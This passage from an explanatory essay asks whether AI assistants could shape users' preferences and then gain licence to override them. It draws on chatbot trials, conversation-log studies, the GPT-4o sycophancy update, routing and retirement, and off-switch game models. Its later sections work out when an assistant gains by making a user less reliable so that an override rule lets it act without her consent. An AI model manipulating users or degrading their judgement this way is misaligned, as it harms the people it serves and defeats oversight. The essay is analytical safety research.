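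*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of similar length by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialized less with other people.

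That finding could mean that heavy use makes people dependent or that people who are becoming dependent use the chatbot more, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not the time people spent with it. Comparisons between the assigned types are more informative, but the differences were small. People with the neutral and engaging voices ended up less dependent than people who used text, by 0.07 and 0.11 points respectively on a scale from 1 to 5. These figures also need careful interpretation, because they adjust for time spent, which the voices themselves increased.

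The two trials' results also seem to conflict on intimate conversation. Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional topics came to rely on the AI more than people who discussed politics did. In the ChatGPT trial, people assigned personal topics became slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything. The trials used different models, questions and comparison topics, so both results could be right, but neither can be assumed to hold generally.

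Average loneliness fell slightly over the 28 days. Fang and colleagues warn that they had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain the drop. Their trial can compare different ways of using ChatGPT, but it can't show how using ChatGPT compares with not using it.

### What ordinary conversations contain

Experiments show what AI systems can do to volunteers, but researchers have to look at real conversations to find out how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion study to the ChatGPT trial, Phang, Lampe and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. Most of the users they sampled talked to ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways,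 and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

The researchers also received 4,076 responses to a survey, 1,743 of them from very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. The heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though most of them didn't. People chose whether to answer, so the survey doesn't measure how common such feelings are among users in general.

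*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) used a similar method to look for something closer to lost autonomy. It analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for three kinds of "disempowerment": false beliefs about reality, value judgements that aren't really the user's own, and actions that conflict with the user's values. The study mostly measured whether a conversation could have such an effect, not whether it did. For example, a user who repeatedly asks the assistant whether she is a good person is handing over a value judgement, but her values may stay the same.

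Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind was about 8%. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message the assistant had written for her. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for distorted actions in 0.018%, and for distorted value judgements in none.

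This last result bears most directly on what people want, but it is hard to interpret because someone whose values have shifted is unlikely to mention it in the chat, particularly if she is happy with the new ones. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably underestimates for this sort of reason. The zero is therefore weak evidence that assistants rarely change people's values, and it doesn't show that they often do.

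Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs-up ratings than average. This seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people enjoyed the extra-sycophantic model less and considered it less useful. But the Claude ratings come from people who chose to leave feedback, and the conversations they rated differed in many other ways.

The Claude study also rated how vulnerable users seemed. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, a category that includes severely compromised capacity. The classifier judged each conversation separately, so it could recognise a user in crisis but had no information about whether earlier conversations had contributed to the crisis. The researchers used the label only to study risk. If a company used the same kind of label to decide whose requests to set aside, the label would not show what had caused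 the vulnerability.

### Comparing people with and without the system

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an inaction policy. An experiment can approximate this comparison by giving some people the system and others a stand-in for inaction.

Each of the experiments above used a different comparison. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison group had no chat, Hackenburg and colleagues' had a chat about something else, and Salvi and colleagues' used a search engine. Kirk and colleagues compared warm models with cold ones. The results therefore measure different effects, and ranking them by size makes little sense. For instance, a cold chatbot may itself change how people feel about AI, so the difference between warm and cold models may not be the whole effect of either.

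A made-up example shows what a comparison group adds. Suppose 2,000 people ask a food assistant to help them eat better, and all of them choose salad over a burger in January. The company randomly gives half of them the soothing assistant that Alice had. The other half get a plain version that takes orders and never comments on their health. Six weeks later, the company offers everyone the same choice again:

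- Of the 1,000 people with the soothing assistant, 300 choose the burger.
- Of the 1,000 people with the plain assistant, 180 choose the burger.

Someone who looked only at the first group would conclude that the assistant had changed 30% of its users. But 18% of the second group switched without any soothing. The estimated influence is the difference:

300/1,000 − 180/1,000 = 0.12

The soothing version raised the share who chose the burger by 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 16). Random assignment matters because it makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including their natural tendency to drift. If people had picked their own version, those already tired of salad might have picked the soothing one.

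Influence can also leave an average unchanged. If the assistant pushed 100 people towards burgers and another 100 towards salad, it would have influenced 200 people without changing the totals. The definition covers this case because it compares every possible course a person's states could take, not just the average outcome. To detect such influence, an experimenter would have to look at subgroups or at how spread out the answers are. The definition also sets no minimum size for influence and doesn't separate good influence from bad, so a useful fact about salt counts if it changes how Alice sees her dinner.

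### Why one person is harder than a thousand

Now suppose Alice is one of the 300. Did the assistant change her mind?

If soothing never turned anyone back towards salad, then about 180 of the 300 people who chose burgers would have switched anyway, and the other 120 switched because of it. On that assumption, there is a 40% chance that the assistant changed Alice. But we can't confirm the assumption from the totals. Soothing may have annoyed some people so much that they stuck to salad when they would otherwise have given up. For each person like that, the assistant must have converted one more of the 300. In the most extreme case, it kept all 180 people who would have switched anyway on salad and converted all 300 who chose burgers. So the chance that it changed Alice could be anything from 40% to 100%, even though the experiment leaves little doubt that it changed many people.

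Following Alice more closely helps only up to a point, because some of the change over six weeks would happen anyway. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people changed their answers unprompted 6% to 20% of the time, depending on how hard the question was. They mostly repeated their answer when seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient, but wavered more when the characteristics were split four to four. Alice has to weigh pleasure against health, so her choice is probably one of the harder kind. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and the models differed more the further apart the sessions were.

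Suppose Alice, left to herself, orders a burger at 15% of meals. A single burger is then almost no evidence of a change. If she orders five in her next ten meals, something has probably changed, because at her usual rate she would order that many or more only about 1% of the time. But we can't identify the cause from her orders alone. She might have started a stressful job, or a good burger place might have opened nearby.

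Asking Alice more often creates another problem, because the questions may change what she wants. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research in which people expressed different preferences depending on how a question was worded, or whether they were asked to choose, rate or price the options. They conclude that measuring a preference influences how it forms. If the assistant asks Alice every evening whether she still cares about her blood pressure, she may come to care more, or grow tired of the subject.

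The company could also experiment on Alice alone, switching the soothing on and off in random weeks to see whether her orders change with it. This works for effects that disappear quickly, like a painkiller's. If the effect builds up over time, as attachment did in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, it will carry over into the weeks without soothing. Teng and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having each person discuss some acts with the persuasive chatbot and others with the neutral one. An assistant could likewise soothe Alice about food but not about money, although being relaxed about one might make her relaxed about the other.

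### Tools for finding out

A company can try to estimate preference shifts before it releases a system. Carroll and colleagues cite an earlier method from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Designers use records of past behaviour to train a model of how users' preferences change in response to what they see. They then simulate the same users under a new recommender and under a baseline they consider safe, and compare the results.

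Testing a system on simulated users can reveal harm before it reaches real people. But the results are only as reliable as the simulated users, whom the designers built from people's reactions to older systems. Simulating users is harder for a chatbot than for a recommender, because a recommender picks from a list of items while a chatbot can say almost anything. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes that people's cognitive states, and how those states change, are known, when in practice someone would have to learn both from data.

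After release, a company can run a randomised holdout, keeping a random group of users on a plainer version for months and comparing them with everyone else. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ferenc Huszár and colleagues that used one. Twitter had kept nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed, which let the researchers measure how far its personalised ranking algorithm amplified politicians' posts. The study measured what people saw, not what they came to want, so a holdout for preferences would also need regular questions or choices like the one between the salad and the burger.

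A holdout has to begin before the influence does. People in it can still use a rival assistant or talk to friends who have the full version, which makes the measured effect smaller. Detecting rare effects also requires large groups. Suppose the full version of an assistant produced signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, the rate in the Claude study, and a plainer version halved it. A study would need roughly 100,000 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is far easier for a company with millions of users to collect than for an outside researcher.

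Of these tools, only interaction logs contain anything about Alice in particular. They can show what the assistant told her, how often, and whether it reassured her before or after she changed her mind. Sometimes that is enough to rule out influence, for instance if she had already gone back to eating burgers before the first reassuring message. Classifiers can search huge numbers of logs, and Phang and colleagues used them to follow about 6,000 heavy users for three months.

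However, researchers can't make this comparison from logs. Sharma and colleagues looked at Claude conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and found that the rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose particularly after May 2025, around the time two new models came out. They don't attribute the rise to the models, because the kind of people who give feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

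For Alice, combining the tools would be most informative. A holdout could show how often six weeks of soothing leads people like her to switch, and the logs could show whether she received the same treatment. Together, they could show that the assistant probably changed her mind, but not prove it. Both depend on the company, which holds the logs and decides whether to run a holdout.

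## Has the whole sequence ever happened? The case of GPT-4o

The closest real case to a completed loop involves GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and later made the default in ChatGPT. Many people grew attached to it. OpenAI came to regard some attachment to ChatGPT as a safety problem, diverted emotional messages away from GPT-4o, and then removed it from ChatGPT. These events resemble the four steps but don't prove a loop. Nobody has shown that OpenAI encouraged the attachment in order to override anyone, and the company didn't argue that people were wrong to want the model when it retired it.

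### April 2025: the flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to training, in which several reward signals score the model's responses and high-scoring responses become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

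OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' reactions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that people who tried this version were also more likely to come back daily, and that how often users returned had become an important measure for the product team.

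OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But the March version that replaced the update was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and it stayed the default for hundreds of millions of people.

### August 2025: removal and return

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the aim was simplicity. Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* reports that he called having to choose a model for each response "really cognitively overwhelming" and said users had asked for ChatGPT to choose for them.

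Many users protested the removal of GPT-4o under the hashtag #keep4o, in what Platformer called the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying users and said it would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in a post to give "plenty of notice" if the company ever retired it (Willison, 2025).

Two weeks later, OpenAI listed emotional reliance among the problems it was working on and said GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy levels of reliance (*Helping people when they need it most*, 2025).

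### September 2025: the router

On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a change to the router, the software that picks a model to answer each message. The router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models spend longer on a problem before they answer, and OpenAI had found in tests that they follow safety guidelines more consistently.

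By the end of the month, people who had chosen GPT-4o were complaining that other models were answering them. Turley replied, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that the router might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". That category is much broader than acute distress. He added that the router switched models one message at a time, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

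Users couldn't turn the routing off and couldn't easily tell when it happened, according to Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. One complained of "silent overrides". Others compared it to having to watch television with the parental controls on when there were no children in the house.

### October 2025: emotional reliance gets a definition

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which describes a "taxonomy", a detailed guide to what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should respond. The part on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

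OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put the number of weekly users at 800 million, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. GPT-5 had been the default for more than two months when OpenAI made the estimate, so it doesn't measure attachment to GPT-4o specifically, or how much of anyone's attachment GPT-4o had caused.

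The company also warned that its detection methods produce false positives, as tests for rare conditions tend to. Suppose that 1,000 people in every million are unhealthily attached, and that a classifier finds 900 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everybody else. It would flag about 1,900 people, more than half of them wrongly. Some of those errors are tolerable if a company only uses the flag to improve its model's replies, but they would be much more serious if it used the flag to decide whose choices to disregard.

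More than 170 clinicians helped with this work by writing ideal responses, rating the safety of the models' responses, or advising on the approach. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the clinicians who reviewed responses found 42% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The comparison covers only the models' replies, so it can't show whether anyone became less reliant.

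### February 2026: retirement

On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It gave reasons about the product, saying that newer models now had the warmth and creative skill people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

*Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, describes what was apparently another reason. According to people briefed on the decision, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, and that they preferred to push users towards safer alternatives.

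Two days before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, Heath (2026) released *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*, a podcast interview with the executive who runs OpenAI's products. Briefly's *OpenAI is officially killing GPT-4o and users are freaking out (again)*, citing Business Insider's coverage, quotes Simo as saying, "Humans are built to develop attachments to intelligent things." According to Briefly's summary, Simo added that newer models have guardrails against harmful attachments. For example, someone who asks whether to leave their wife should get help weighing the pros and cons instead of a verdict. These remarks explain how OpenAI designs the newer models, but Simo doesn't offer them as the reason for retiring GPT-4o.

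Business and university customers could still use the model in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers can still use it through OpenAI's programming interface, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that it will be available there until 14 January 2027. Some users built their own versions through that interface, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026).

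### What the protesters objected to

The best study of the protest, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), covers its first days. It uses 1,482 English-language posts from X with the #keep4o hashtag, dated 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded every post for ten themes. About 27% of the posts expressed a personal bond with the model, for instance by describing it as a friend or a source of comfort. About 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the themes.

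Some of the anger was about losing the choice itself. One user compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who yanks a plate away and says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!"

Lai then counted words to test whether people who complained about losing a choice were more likely to talk about rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, consent or fair process, compared with 14.9% of the others. The posts that mentioned a loss of choice weren't significantly more likely to use the language of grief or friendship.

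This result rests on very few posts. Only 31 used coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", and 16 of those also talked about rights. Rights came up about as often in the 41 posts that described the loss of choice explicitly but less harshly as in posts that barely mentioned the loss. People who write "forced" may also be more inclined to write about rights. Lai therefore interprets the figures as an association, although the paper's abstract calls the loss of choice a "key catalyst" of the protest.

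The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings in public, so the study is good evidence of what the most vocal users objected to but not of how many others agreed. It also shows that people had different reasons for wanting GPT-4o. A designer who has spent months learning how to get good work out of a model has a practical reason to keep it, so a company would be wrong to treat every such wish as emotional reliance.

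### How well the events fit the four steps

The influence step is plausible, because OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on what users liked, and the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that a warm model can create attachment, although the trial used a different model. But lonely people may have sought out GPT-4o because it was warm. Nobody has measured how much of the attachment came from the model's influence rather than from who chose to use it.

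The classification step happened, but OpenAI's taxonomy describes use that crowds out the rest of someone's life, and a preference for GPT-4o doesn't meet that definition. Some outside researchers have come closer to treating the preference itself as a symptom. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety concern. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) suggests detecting attachment from signals such as repeated returns to a model after notice that it will be retired. The paper recommends a gradual transition with the old and new models both available for a while, and doesn't propose overruling anyone. But a user who keeps returning to GPT-4o because she prefers it would produce the same signal.

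The licence is harder to find. No published rule let OpenAI take GPT-4o away from people because they were attached to it. The router did have a rule that let it replace the chosen model when a conversation became sensitive, but that rule depended on what someone was writing about at that moment, and OpenAI announced it almost two months before publishing the taxonomy.

The router is the better candidate for the override. It acted against a choice the user had just made, because of her apparent state. If GPT-4o had helped cause a user's distress, and the router had then moved her to another model on the grounds of that distress, all four steps would have happened to one person. Given the number of users, this has probably happened to somebody. But no published record documents the whole sequence in one person, and the override would have been mild, since the same company's chatbot would still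 have answered her, only in a different manner for one or a few messages.

The retirement was a bigger loss for users but fits the pattern less well. It took the model away from everyone, including people who only used it to draft advertisements, and the public reasons didn't depend on anything being wrong with what users wanted. If the Wall Street Journal's sources are right, protecting users was part of the reason, but the judgement may have been about the model's behaviour rather than its users' preferences.

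The retirement resembles a loop more than it first appears to, because OpenAI helped to produce the low usage that it later cited. After August, only people who paid at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Free users who missed it couldn't be among the 0.1%. This still isn't a self-licensing loop, since low demand isn't a defect in anybody's preference. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is about 100,000 people, and To Vima says it could be hundreds of thousands.

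### Paternalism or a product recall?

Many of the users who protested saw the routing as paternalism, because they were adults paying for a particular model and the company was deciding when they could talk to it. Some believed that GPT-4o had done them a great deal of good. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. The users could also point out that in April OpenAI had treated people's liking for a version of GPT-4o as sufficient reason to release it despite its testers' doubts, yet by the autumn the router was replacing GPT-4o even for people who liked it.

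OpenAI's defenders can answer that the company had learned from a mistake. After the April update, it wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was its own responsibility. On this view, the later measures were closer to recalling a faulty product than to correcting customers. Recalling a heater because it starts fires doesn't imply that customers were wrong to want warmth.

People have attributed serious harms to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. In early 2026, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered breakdowns, and at least one who had killed another person. These are allegations, and the courts will have to decide what ChatGPT contributed. A victims'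 group, the Human Line Project, says that most of the 300 cases of delusion it has compiled involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model for over a year, so it would probably appear in most cases even if it were no worse than the alternatives.

The recall argument works best for the retirement and for messages from people in acute danger. A company doesn't have to run a model forever, and someone who is planning to hurt herself may need a more careful reply regardless of which model she selected. The argument works less well for merely emotional messages. A man who wants to talk about his divorce with the model he pays for isn't in danger, but he has no way to tell the router that.

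The private reason for the retirement also creates a problem for OpenAI's side. A user who reads that demand has fallen can dispute that, but she can't dispute a judgement that the model is bad for people like her if the company never tells her it has made one.

### Was it deliberate?

OpenAI had little reason to encourage attachment as a pretext for overriding people, because it already controlled which models ChatGPT offered and could retire any of them without finding fault with its users.

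OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave attached users alone. They came back more often, and the attempts to move them to other models brought protests and bad publicity. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four people with access to the message, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That goal also gave the company a motive to make its chatbot attractive.

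GPT-4o also did not plan any of this. OpenAI designed the router and chose the retirement date, and both decisions took conversations away from the model.

The GPT-4o case is still close to the institutional form of the loop. The product team tracked how often people returned. Another team was responsible for the model's tone and had objected to the April update. Safety staff and clinicians worked out what unhealthy reliance looked like, and the router intervened when a conversation turned sensitive. OpenAI's descriptions of the router cover what the user is writing about, but not whether ChatGPT's earlier replies contributed to her state of mind.

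This gap matters more as safety systems keep longer records. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced short notes that carry warning signs from one chat into later ones. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for risks of self-harm or harm to others. If a company extended such notes to emotional reliance, the notes should also record what its chatbot did to encourage that reliance.

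OpenAI could check whether the first two steps were connected. In April 2025, it tested the sycophantic version on some users before releasing it to everyone. If the company still has the logs, it could run its emotional-reliance classifier on those users' conversations and on those of a comparison group from the same test. More signs of reliance among the early users would suggest that the update helped cause what OpenAI later classified as a problem. This comparison might well miss a real effect, because the two groups used different versions for only a short time.

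Even a clear result would not show whether anyone intended it. The most direct evidence of intent would be a document, written before users became attached, in which someone proposed using their attachment as grounds to override them. A pattern of decisions could also be evidence. Suppose a company kept choosing versions of a model that made more users count as "reliant", even when those versions didn't improve ratings or return visits. Ordinary commercial motives would explain that poorly. Or suppose the company treated reliance as a reason to ignore a user's request to cancel her subscription, but never as a reason to question her decision to renew it. Concern for the user would explain that even less well.

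Researchers would need an experiment to tell whether a model acting on its own makes users reliant because their reliance gives it control. They could train two copies of an assistant that are identical except that one gains control over a user's choices once a classifier flags her as reliant. If that copy made people more reliant than the other did, the licence to override them would be driving the influence.

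## When would a system gain from completing the loop?

A licence to override someone gives an AI system a reason to change what she wants only if the system does better by overriding her than by asking her. Much of the formal work on that choice builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models when a robot would let a human switch it off.

### Why a system would ask at all

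In the game, a robot is considering an action that has some value U for a human. She knows U but can't fully describe her preferences, so the robot has to guess U. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or announce its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. The robot's only goal is to do what is good for her.

If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Asking therefore keeps the good actions and removes the bad ones, so it can't be worse than acting. Compared with the robot's next best option, asking gains

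Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) )

The first term is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting without asking. The gain is the smaller of the two because the robot would otherwise have chosen the option with the smaller expected loss. The gain is above zero whenever the action could turn out good or bad, even if the robot is 99% sure that it is good.

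But people make mistakes, and the gain shrinks as they make more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because it is already clear what the car should do, and the toddler pressing the switch would be weak evidence that anything is wrong.

If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from asking a fallible person is

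Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how quickly her chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better for her, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. If she pressed the switch at random, π′ would be zero and the robot couldn't gain by asking. So in this model, the robot defers to her only because her decisions follow her interests. Six weeks of misleading reassurance could make them follow her interests less closely.

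### Disobedience pays more with less rational people

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders. The robot learns the human's preferences from the orders and can disobey when it estimates that another action would suit her better. The paper defines the robot's "autonomy advantage" as the extra reward it expects to earn for her compared with following each order.

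The best possible robot's advantage is never negative, and the robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. In the long run, its advantage is larger with less rational people. The robot takes longer to reach that advantage, because an erratic person's orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

A robot that cares only about its owner has no reason to make her less rational. Doing so would increase the advantage of overriding her over obeying her, but because obeying her gets worse. Once the robot has learned her preferences, it picks the best action no matter how bad her orders are, so her final outcome is the same. She also does worse while it is learning.

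A company could accidentally reward an assistant for making users worse at choosing. Suppose it trained the assistant on a score that measured how much better the assistant's choices were than the user's own. The assistant could then raise its score by making the user's choices worse.

Milli and colleagues also found in simulations that a robot could do worse than one that always obeyed if its model left out some of the things the human cared about. Misjudging how rational the human is can change what the theoretically best robot does, but it doesn't affect a simpler robot that acts on whichever preferences make her past orders most likely. They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

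Both models treat the human's rationality as fixed, and so do more recent ones. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a human who makes random errors when two options are close in value, but both players know the size of those errors from the start. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) adds a second robot and assumes that the human plays a fixed strategy. In a self-licensing loop, the system can change the human's rationality.

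### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest with a simplification from *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), in which a person makes the right decision with probability p. Suppose Alice's assistant is thinking of replacing her Friday order with a meal of its own choice. The swap is worth +1 to her with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. If the assistant asks, she judges the swap correctly with probability p, and refusing it is worth zero. The expected values for Alice are:

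- Asking: 0.6 × p − 0.4 × (1 − p) = p − 0.4
- Acting directly: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

The two are equal when p is 0.6. A careful operator might therefore write a rule that lets the assistant override Alice only when p is below 0.6. This is a good rule if nobody can change p.

Now suppose that Alice starts with p at 0.9, so asking her is worth 0.5, and that the assistant's influence lowers p to 0.55. Asking is now worth only 0.15, so the rule permits an override, and acting directly gives her 0.2. An audit of that Friday alone would show that the override made Alice better off by 0.05. But she was getting 0.5 before the assistant changed her, so the loop has left her 0.3 worse off.

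The assistant would gain nothing from completing the loop if it valued only her good and had accurate beliefs. The best it can do for her is the larger of p − 0.4 and 0.2, which never rises when p falls. It would rather raise p, for instance by explaining what her blood pressure readings mean.

This conclusion depends on the example being simple. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the human and the AI system know different things, giving the human more information can make the system defer less. It also cites research showing that a system that shares the human's goals can still have a reason to tamper with what she observes.

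### A private benefit

Suppose next that the assistant gains b whenever the swap goes ahead, whether or not it helps Alice. For example, the operator might earn a commission, or training might have rewarded the assistant for completed swaps. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to repeated choices between acting and asking. Its system accepts oversight because of the rewards it has learned, not because it is unsure what the human wants. In such a system, a reward for completing tasks could compete directly with the reward for asking.

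When p is 0.9 and the assistant asks, Alice approves 58% of the time: 0.6 × 0.9 for good swaps, plus 0.4 × 0.1 for bad ones that she allows by mistake. The assistant gains from obtaining the licence if

0.2 + b > 0.5 + 0.58b

which is true when b is above about 0.71. It has to value getting its way roughly 70% as much as it values a good result for Alice. If it gives her interests no weight at all, any positive b is enough.

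Without the rule, an assistant with such a large b would override her. The rule prevents this while she is reliable, but gives the assistant a reason to make her unreliable. If the rule never allowed overrides, lowering p to 0.55 would reduce her approvals from 58% to 51%, so the assistant would lose by confusing her.

The assistant could still try to make Alice agree to everything. Wängberg and colleagues let a person's reliability differ between good and bad actions, which covers someone who always says yes. Asking such a person yields 0.2 + b, the same as overriding her, so an assistant that can easily talk Alice into its swaps doesn't need a licence to override her. The loop becomes attractive when she is stubborn about the choice but easier to confuse about the facts, or when the rule depends on a measure of reliability that the assistant can lower without changing her mind.

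Time matters as well, because one licence can cover many decisions. If b is 1, the assistant gains 0.12 per decision from having the licence. Suppose lowering her reliability means a loss of 3 units to the assistant, from effort and risk of discovery. It would take 25 dinners to make up for that loss. A system that manages someone's meals for years therefore has more to gain than a chatbot they use once.

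### Sincere overconfidence

An assistant can have a reason to seek the licence even without a private benefit. If it assigns probability q to the swap helping Alice, its expected payoff is 2q − 1 from acting and q + p − 1 from asking. The difference is q − p, so acting has the higher expected payoff whenever the assistant is more confident in the swap (q) than in her judgement (p).

The true value of q is 0.6, but suppose the assistant believes it is 0.95. With p at 0.9, it expects 0.90 from acting and 0.85 from asking. The rule still forbids an override, so the assistant expects a gain of 0.05 from bringing p below the threshold. It thinks this would help her, but it would leave her 0.3 worse off.

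| Assistant | Value it expects from asking (p = 0.9) | Value it expects from overriding | Does it gain from the licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, values only Alice's good | 0.50 | 0.20 | No |
| Accurate, with private benefit b | 0.50 + 0.58b | 0.20 + b | If b is above about 0.71 |
| Overconfident (q = 0.95), values only Alice's good | 0.85 | 0.90 | Yes |

The two motives also add up. An assistant that puts q at 0.8 isn't overconfident enough to choose the licence for Alice's sake alone, but it would choose it if it also gained a private benefit of only about 0.38.

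One objection is that making Alice less reliable would also lead her to choose worse at work and with her money. A caring assistant would notice this, and a gain of 0.05 on dinner could hardly outweigh it. This is a good reason to doubt that a sincere assistant would confuse her on purpose for the sake of one decision. The objection is weaker if the assistant also manages her money and is just as overconfident about that, since it would expect to make up for her mistakes there too. Overconfidence could also sustain an incidental loop, because an assistant that is pleased with its overrides has little reason to ask why it needs so many.

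Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident system will be hard to correct. A system's uncertainty should match how much it knows about what people want. They don't recommend making systems as uncertain as possible, because a system with no idea what people want can't help them.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

In the worked example, Alice's judgement of what is good for her counts above the threshold, and the assistant's counts below it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of problem more generally, for agents that learn what they should aim for while acting and may be able to influence what they learn.

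In the paper's main example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and adopt whichever goal a parent recommends. Being a banker scores 10 on the banker's goal, while being a doctor scores only 1 on the doctor's goal. The child can ask either parent.

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. In an unriggable process, the agent's behaviour can't change the goal it expects to end up with. Formally, the sum

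Σ P(h | π) e(h)

has to be the same for every policy π the agent could follow, from any point onwards. Here h is a possible history of actions and observations, and e(h) is the average of the goals the agent might have learned by the end of it. If each parent is equally likely to say either thing, independently of the other, the child expects a fifty-fifty mix whichever one it asks, so the process is unriggable.

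The child's choice can still matter, however, because the parents may disagree. An uninfluenceable process rules this out too. The right goal depends only on facts about the world, and whatever the agent observes is just evidence about those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

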